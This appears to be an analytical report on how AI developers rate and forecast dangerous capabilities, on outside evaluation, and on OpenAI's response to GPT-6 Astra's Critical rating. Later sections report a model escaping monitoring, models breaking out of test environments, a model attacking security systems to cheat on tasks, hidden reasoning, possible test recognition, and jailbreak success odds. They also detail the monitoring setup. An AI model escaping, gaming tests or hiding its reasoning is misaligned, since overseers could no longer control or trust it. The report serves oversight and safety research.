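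Take again the invented 30% chance that the models gave novices dangerous help, and suppose that such help would triple the odds of success. A trial with 73% power would miss that effect 27% of the time, and would find nothing at least 95% of the time if AI had no effect. A null result therefore lowers the probability from 30% to about 11%, or to about 22% if dangerous help only doubles the odds. The AI group did slightly worse, which lowers both figures further, but not below 5%. The companies probably rated these models higher than their abilities deserved. But with a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the higher rating was still the right decision under the decision rule, and one null result of this size would not have been enough to reverse it.

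The forecasters revised their estimates in the same direction and about as cautiously. They estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the result. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, the median estimate was 0.7%.

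Those answers give a very rough value for M. Raising the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 0.3% to 0.7% adds $4 billion a year in expected losses. If safeguards could prevent all of that increase, a miss would be 20 times as costly as a false alarm that cost $200 million a year. The $4 billion figure is probably too high for a single rating, because the forecasters were judging what such a trial result would indicate about the world, not the effect of one company's model.

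A second study from the same month shows why question-and-answer tests alone would have suggested a larger danger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. AI had helped very little with laboratory work, so a rating that relies on computer-based tests will tend to be too high until models get better at helping with laboratory work too.

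Neither study tested Astra or any other model from 2026. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, explains in a post for METR (2026) why such evidence arrives late. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Benchmarks used to provide evidence sooner, but models now beat the experts on most of them. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which is manageable, but it also took four people more than a year.

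That schedule suits closed models, because their developers can tighten safeguards if a trial gives worrying results. A precautionary rating applies during the months before anyone runs the trial.

### Who decides and who checks

OpenAI's leadership makes the decision with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. For Astra, the group also had a full report on the safeguards, and the public got a summary that left out details an attacker could use.

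The board's safety committee has sometimes slowed a release. Zico Kolter, who has chaired the committee, testified that it twice "formally requested a delay of models" (Not For Private Gain, 2026). He also said that requests for more data had caused other delays and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's corporate structure, found this encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in. The group also doubts the committee's independence.

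Developers have a conflict of interest when they rate their own systems. The same company sets the threshold, chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results, but bears only part of the harm if the rating is too low. An outside reviewer with good access could check the company's judgement, provided the reviewer can also publish any disagreement.

Anthropic has gone furthest towards allowing this. In October 2026, it began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company. Anthropic argues it can't publish all of its evidence, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power. Outside evaluators therefore see the evidence in private and publish reasoned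 conclusions.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto the six METR staff's conclusions. The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's earlier reading of Anthropic's private August Risk Report shows what such access can reveal. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered this more likely too high than too low, but thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

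The difference matters because a doubling of progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. "Not yet by a factor of 2" reads as though Anthropic had ruled out reaching that threshold, while the private text reads more as though it could not. Without METR, the public would not have known that the two versions differed in tone. But readers still can't see most of the figures behind either version, so they have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

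OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but the resulting pilot is apparently much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. They publish their own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

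Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. That right matters a lot because it lets readers tell whether a result was obtained under restrictions. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors, notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, and concludes that the pilot still falls short of Altman's pledge.

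The subject of these pilots limits their use for risk ratings more than their length does. OpenAI describes them as assessments of alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so an assessor could finish the work without examining whether Astra belongs at High in biology or whether two hardened targets count as "many".

METR has also reviewed several companies at once, outside any product launch. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a single public report, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. This kind of review can identify a dangerous model before anyone plans to release it. By refusing approval, a company can still keep the facts that would embarrass it most out of the public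 report, but METR can take those facts into account in its conclusions.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would answer part of the objection without anyone having to trust an insider. Any evaluator with access to the model can rerun a public benchmark and compare the result with the developer's. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with its 41 research bugs or its trials against an unnamed browser, and the two definite ratings of 2026 relied heavily on such private evidence.

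## Forecasting when a threshold will be crossed

A rating describes a model that already exists. Because safeguards take time to build, developers also want to know when a later model will need a higher rating. Most forecasts of this kind extend a trend. Suppose a measure of ability doubles every d months, its current value is V, and the capability threshold corresponds to a value of S. Then

time to crossing = d × log2(S / V)

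The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the model reaches the threshold. A model at one-eighth of the threshold needs three more, which would take 21 months at seven months each, or 12 months at four months each.

| Current value, as a share of the threshold | Doublings left | Months to crossing, doubling every 7 months | Months to crossing, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
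| 1/2 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 21 | 12 |
| 1/32 | 5 | 35 | 20 |

A twofold error in the measured value shifts the forecast date by one doubling time. Errors of that size are common. When AISI gave one model a larger token budget, its time horizon on hacking tasks rose sixfold, from about 40 minutes to four hours. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, so even with a doubling time of four months, a forecast based on the lower figure would have been about ten months too late.

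### Extending one benchmark

The simplest forecast uses only past scores on one test and the models' release dates. If the score rises by r points a month, it will reach the threshold in (S − V) / r months, where S is the threshold score and V is the current score.

Percentages rarely rise in a straight line, though. They tend to rise slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

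A common remedy is to extrapolate the log-odds of the score, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of the score itself. If the log-odds on FrontierMath rose steadily over those 14 months, the score would have gained only about seven points in the first two months, reaching 12%. A straight line through the scores from those two months would have reached 97.6% after more than two years instead of 14 months.

Even an accurate forecast of a test score may not show why a rating rises. The jump in OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores in 2025 was a correct sign that a High rating was close, but the first model rated High did no better on that test than its predecessor.

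### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has no ceiling at 100%, because evaluators can always add longer tasks. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Skilled people attempt each task first, and the time they need serves as the measure of difficulty. METR then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

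Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%.

The 50% success rate used to measure a time horizon is an average over very different tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore be reliable at a dangerous task well before its horizon reaches that task's length.

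The trend depends on which models and tasks it includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times estimated from METR's earlier set of 170 tasks and its expanded set of 228.

| Models in the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (older models not re-tested) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

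The revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. On the 131-day trend, this increase of 0.63 doublings would bring a forecast forward by almost three months. The human times are also uncertain, since METR had measured them for only five of its 31 longest tasks. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this noise might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A 60% reduction would delay a forecast by nearly six months on the same trend.

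Forecasters also can't assume that a horizon measured on one kind of work applies to another. METR's tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. If horizons double every four months, that is a lag of roughly two years. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

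By February 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the newest models precisely. It estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end equals METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, so the interval includes anything from no progress to a twelvefold gain. METR has warned since May that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

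In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of much longer, more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a four-month doubling time for the original plot and reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

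Forecasts based on the time horizon have a mixed record. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 hours as the 20th percentile and 40 as the 80th. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and reaching it took more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative but warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally.

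METR made a more cautious kind of forecast for OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). It measured the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged that further development was unlikely to raise it to 20 hours within six months. The formula supports this judgment. Twenty hours was 2.9 doublings away, which would take 8.5 months even on the fastest trend of 89 days per doubling. The date falls within six months only if the calculation uses that trend and starts from the top of METR's interval (350 minutes).

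It is hard to tell whether METR's forecast was right, because its tests became unreliable just below 20 hours and it had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. But METR had deliberately set the 20-hour line low, because it thought its threat models required much harder tasks. A forecast that a model will stay below such a line can be useful even when nobody can predict when the real threshold will be crossed.

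### Combined indices

An index merges many benchmarks into one score, so it can continue when any single benchmark saturates. The inputs are the results of many models on many tests. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the formula for an index of mathematics questions, scaled to be comparable with the Epoch Capabilities Index, is

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

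where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the question and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer program finds the values that best fit all the results at once. Forecasters then extend θ in a straight line.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its main index had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. If a capability threshold corresponded to a score of 190 (an invented figure), the trend would reach it about 14 months later.

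No one has established which score corresponds to any threshold for weapons or hacking, and a single score hides differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. At 14 points a year, the gap between the two subjects equals about five months of progress. Epoch AI later gave the same model an overall score of 169. Any threshold set as a number would have to be adjusted for such revisions.

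Models with the same score can also differ in real work. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the index, but averaged 17 points less when Epoch AI graded both on tasks from its own staff's work. Neither met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The choice of benchmarks also affects the trend. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that this version contains more programming and agent tasks, while high scores on Epoch AI's version depend mainly on mathematics. Todd would watch Anthropic's version more closely to forecast AI self-improvement. That seems right, although outsiders can't recompute Anthropic's version.

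### Scaling laws

Scaling laws start from the resources that go into a model, so they can produce a forecast before the model exists. They predict its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. A usual form is

L = E + A / C^α

C is training compute, E is the loss that no model can get below, and researchers fit A and α to smaller training runs. A second curve converts loss into a score on a task. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had used this approach to successfully predict GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

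Each further gain of the same size takes more compute under such a law. If α were 0.05, halving the part of the loss above E would take about a million times as much compute.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the long first stage of training. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on Epoch AI's scale, a forecast from loss alone would have missed about 19 months' worth of progress, including the step that first took OpenAI's biology rating from low to medium.

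### Asking forecasters

People can consider what a curve leaves out, such as a planned data centre or a change in training methods. In a survey, each person gives a date or a probability, and the organisers usually report the median. Once the outcome is known, the Brier score measures the error of a probability p as (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who gave 70% to an event that happened scores 0.09.

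Recent forecasts have erred in both directions. Cotra underestimated progress in software, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the measured speed-up of AI research to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that many people thought extreme. In biology, the experts and forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected AI to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. People may assume that the progress they see on a computer will carry over to work that depends on manual skill and equipment.

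AI models don't yet solve this problem. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on scientific advances that came after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 correctly predicted whether an advance would happen by a given date 49.1% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57.0% of the time. Its predicted dates were late by a median of 6.5 months. That figure probably exaggerates the lateness, because the date questions cover only advances that had happened by March 2026. It leaves out any advance that the model expected too early and that had not happened by then.

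### When trends break

All the trend methods assume that the future pace resembles the past. Epoch AI tested how well this works on each of four measures of ability, using eight curves that ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to only the early data, checked the predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

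On three of the four measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate. On the fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best.

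The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can easily use reinforcement learning. If that explains the acceleration, ratings should rise sooner than a general trend suggests for cybersecurity, where a program can also check whether an exploit works, and later for laboratory biology.

Whether the time horizon grows exponentially or faster matters much less over short periods than over long ones, so a developer planning one release ahead can mostly ignore the question. Todd notes that many people expect growth to become faster than exponential. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Three doublings then take about 11 months, compared with 12 if every doubling took four months, and ten take about 26 months instead of 40.

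The Epoch index rose faster than its earlier trend in autumn 2026, but one pair of models is too little to establish a new pace. The index went from 169 for GPT-6 Astra to 174 for Fable 5.2 in 67 days, a rate of 27 points a year, which is nearly double the earlier trend. At that rate, it would reach the hypothetical threshold of 190 in seven months instead of 14. But the earlier trend predicted a rise of 2.6 points in those 67 days, and the additional rise of about 2.4 points is smaller than the revision to Astra's score.

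The change in training loss is much larger. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two lines to these figures, excluding the figure for an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A further fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

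Whether the new rate will last depends on its cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the fast decline in loss is a one-off catch-up, and extrapolating it would be a mistake. If AI is instead doing much of the research, the decline could continue or get steeper. The loss data alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

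Other measures did not break in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR offered on 5 December to explain this. Models may differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, so a model that predicts text much better won't necessarily solve long tasks much better. Until someone tests this hypothesis, a developer that sees loss break from its trend has good reason to run its dangerous-capability tests early, but not to move every forecast forward sevenfold.

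### How a smooth average can hide a sudden gain

Even a correct forecast of average ability can miss a new dangerous skill. If a model's score on 100 tasks rises from 60% to 61%, the whole gain may come from one task that the model used to always fail and now always completes.

Sudden gains also occur when an attack requires a chain of successful steps. The table shows the chance of completing a 32-step attack, the length of AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. The calculation multiplies the chances of success at each step, as Anterola and colleagues do, assuming that every step is equally hard and that the attack ends at the first failure.

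| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 98% takes the whole attack from a rare success to an even chance. A test that records only complete attacks shows almost no progress until shortly before the model becomes dangerous. The average number of steps completed gives an earlier warning. On AISI's real version, that average had risen almost sixfold by February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack. Real models can retry a failed step, so their progress may not follow the table exactly.

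METR (2026) makes a similar case against pass-or-fail scoring in a July note on measuring AI research. The note proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human researcher becomes better value than an AI agent. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvements, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did. The tested models' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. A continuous measure like this can show progress while every model still fails at the full job. But METR ran only six expensive trials, and agents may do well on a public contest because their developers trained them on it.

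Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden gains are real. Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). On tasks such as adding multi-digit numbers, small models did no better than chance, and then larger ones succeeded. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

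Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, steady improvement in getting each digit right looks like a sudden jump. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly.

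Later work supported part of the original claim. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tests stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level, even with continuous scoring. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a weaker model on a task made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, this let them predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

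Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling a gain large or sudden requires a scale on which every point represents the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature, and that no such scale exists for AI ability. If Lewis is right, the debate over emergence can't be fully settled, because the same gain can look sudden on one scale and gradual on another.

A risk rating, though, often depends on whether an attack succeeds, and success is usually all-or-nothing. An exploit that is 95% finished doesn't give the attacker access to the server. Harm can therefore jump even if the underlying skill improves smoothly. Partial-credit scores are still better for forecasting, because they show how fast the skill is improving before the jump.

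### The record of the developers' own warnings

Developers have an advantage over outside forecasters because they can see models that they haven't released. Their public warnings have mostly been right.

| Warning | What the developer expected | What followed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | A substantial probability that the next model would need ASL-3 protections | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | About three months |
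| OpenAI on biology, 18 June 2025 | High for some successors of o3, no date given | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | 29 days |
| OpenAI on cybersecurity, 18 November 2025 | High "in the near future" | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 79 days |

The biology warning covered a group of models but gave no date. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach High. OpenAI had made a similar remark four months earlier, but o3 then stayed below High. The crossing came about five months after that earlier remark, but anyone who had acted on the remark would have expected the crossing one major model too soon.

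In cybersecurity, however, a forecaster with only the outside evidence would have seen no reason for OpenAI's warning. OpenAI based the warning on its own tests, where GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much better than GPT-5. Irregular, which tested the models separately, found them about equal, with the newer one slightly weaker in places. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved none of Irregular's six hard challenges, while GPT-5 had solved one. OpenAI attributed much of the improvement in its own tests to a feature that let the new model keep working after its context window filled up, and Irregular had too little time to explore that feature.

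If safeguards take two months to prepare, 79 days is enough notice but 29 days is too short. The developers had more time than the public because they could start preparing before announcing anything.

All three warnings were correct, but three is a small sample. By the calculation used earlier for Astra's successes, the true rate of correct warnings could still be as low as 37%. The warnings were also hard to get wrong, because "soon" has no deadline and the developer decides the later rating. A company that has publicly predicted High has little reason to resist a precautionary High rating. Without a deadline, no one can calculate a Brier score for the warnings. A forecast such as "70% within three months" would be much more useful, and outsiders could check it.

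Some ratings rose without comparable notice. A forecaster who followed OpenAI's debugging scores could have predicted GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating for self-improvement, but there was no dated public warning beforehand, as there was for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's misalignment rating rose in August 2026 because of incidents, which trends in ability would not have predicted.

Anthropic's latest warning is about automated research, and people already disagree about whether it came in time. In a November 2026 filing for its public share offering, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of progress with AI as a plausible cause. A few days later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz, its central finding is that progress was about twice as fast as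 from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, which would make the lead time zero or less. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The interval includes values well below two, so the public figures don't prove that Anthropic crossed the threshold. They do suggest that "may imminently" understates how close it was. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't determine whether the threshold was crossed.

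This kind of measurement will usually come late. METR points out that faster progress in capabilities can be seen only once a model is finished. By then the developer has already been working at the faster pace for some time.

### Three things a forecast has to get right

A forecast date can be wrong because progress was faster or slower than expected, because the threshold corresponded to a different test score than assumed, or because test scores didn't track the harm.

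Forecasting methods address the pace of capability gains. A model at one-eighth of the threshold will reach it in 12 months if its capability doubles every four months, and in 21 months if it doubles every seven. More data, a range of curves instead of one, and early access to unreleased models can narrow the gap between such estimates, but a sudden break like the one in OpenAI's training loss can widen it again.

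An error in placing the threshold can matter just as much. Suppose the doubling time is exactly four months, but the real threshold could be four times higher or lower than the developer's estimate. The crossing could then come anywhere from four to 20 months from now, and even a perfect forecast of the test score would not narrow that range. The range can be wider when people define the threshold differently. METR's *Notes* lists a February 2026 model that predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, while Anthropic may already have crossed its own threshold for automated research. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by comparing test scores with what people can do with a model's help, as the laboratory trial in biology did.

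The link between test results and harm is harder to quantify. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular programming test. Newsroom America reported that in METR's newest tests, AI models designed evaluations, a part of AI research, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A trend on automatically scored tasks could therefore reach the threshold years before a model can do the whole job. A model could also become dangerous before the trend reaches the threshold, if it can cause harm in a way that none of the tests covers.

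Better forecasting can reduce only the uncertainty about how fast capabilities improve. In biology, models have beaten experts on some tests for more than a year, so a developer would learn more from another laboratory trial than from a more accurate trend line. In cybersecurity, a better estimate of the pace is more useful because evaluators can watch a model attack realistic targets, and these tests resemble the real harm more closely.

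## What to do once the rating rises

Once a rating rises, the developer has to prevent harm while it is still building the safeguards the new rating requires. It usually contains the system inside the company, tells the people who need to know, strengthens and tests the safeguards, limits access, and then decides whether to release the system or keep offering it. Containment comes first because the developer can start it within hours and undo it if the higher rating turns out to be wrong.

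### OpenAI's handling of Astra

OpenAI roughly followed this order with Astra.

| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident in July | OpenAI halts some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| 7 August | It announces that Astra may be Critical and pauses work on Astra that falls short of new security rules |
| 18 August | It publishes its new monitoring and security requirements, with its largest training run still on hold |
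| 28 August | It restarts that run |
| 1 September | It confirms the Critical rating and judges the safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI links the two-week halt to the Hugging Face incident. The rating did not cause it, although the halt covered some of Astra's training. The largest run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI did not need its results to release the current version. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and product work continued throughout.

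The rating led OpenAI to isolate its test environments, restrict Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthen the protection of its weights. Eleven days later, many tasks involving Astra had yet to move to the new environments, and OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work.

OpenAI's framework is stricter and requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It can argue that it announced stricter controls on the same day as the possible rating and paused whatever did not meet them. But it was still defining some requirements over the following weeks, so on a strict reading it should have stopped more.

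OpenAI told the public at once and planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. OpenAI also promised to give its outside testers recommended security controls. That was sensible, because models had reached real computer systems from test environments at Irregular and AISI that summer.

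### Watching the model and testing the safeguards

OpenAI's new monitoring works in stages and uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which are slower and use more computing power, to examine the model's actions and reasoning. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The alert may take another 30 minutes, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the system first detects it.

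An hour is short compared with the 29 hours Astra needed to break into a hardened browser, but long enough for a model to delete files or copy a password. By November, OpenAI could stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. That doesn't include the time it takes to notice the problem. The system also stops a training job automatically if it detects that the model has reached the internet.

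The safeguards have to protect against both malicious users and a model that takes harmful actions on its own. To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A refusal rate of 91.5% would not stop a patient attacker by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, eight attempts would give the attacker a 51% chance of at least one success, and 20 attempts would give 83%. Suppose the developer also closes the account after a refused attempt one time in five (an invented figure). The chance of success before the account closes is then

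0.085 / (1 − 0.915 × 0.8) ≈ 32%

Refusals therefore work much better when the developer also monitors each account over time, though an attacker can open new accounts. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts aren't, and it leaves out OpenAI's separate filters.

OpenAI tested whether the model would misbehave on its own by giving it very hard or impossible hacking tasks and leaving a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra also set off about half as many alerts for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

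Those results are encouraging, but Astra is also better than Sol at hiding its reasoning, so fewer alerts could mean better behaviour, less visible misbehaviour or both. The tests with a tempting way to cheat are stronger evidence because they record what the model did, though it might have behaved well because it recognised the test.

### Limiting access and deciding on release

OpenAI first opened Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version with stricter limits. For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI made the model refuse a wider range of requests. It warned that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT and the Codex programming tool, the user may be able to review a paused action and continue,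 but in software that calls the model directly, the task stops.

Before a release, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on the safeguards, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower access. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, which is fast given that the company was writing its requirements for a Critical model in those weeks. Outsiders saw only a summary of the evidence that Astra met those requirements.

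OpenAI had also learned that a safeguard protects only the systems it runs on. It believes the protections on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but it wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do.

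### When people already use the system

If a system is already public when its rating rises, the developer can't delay the release while it improves the safeguards. The developer needs restrictions that take effect quickly and that it can relax later. OpenAI's protections for GPT-5.3-Codex show that such restrictions are possible, although OpenAI introduced them with the model rather than after a later change of rating.

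OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated classifiers look for suspicious hacking activity and send risky requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. Users can regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity, and companies can apply for access for a whole team. The restrictions applied to whole accounts at first, but OpenAI planned to judge most requests individually so that one suspicious request would not affect a developer's other work.

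Rerouting gives flagged users a weaker answer, which does far less damage than banning them. This matters because most of the people affected will be innocent. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are malicious, and that the classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones (all invented figures). It would reroute 90 malicious requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the rerouted requests would be malicious.

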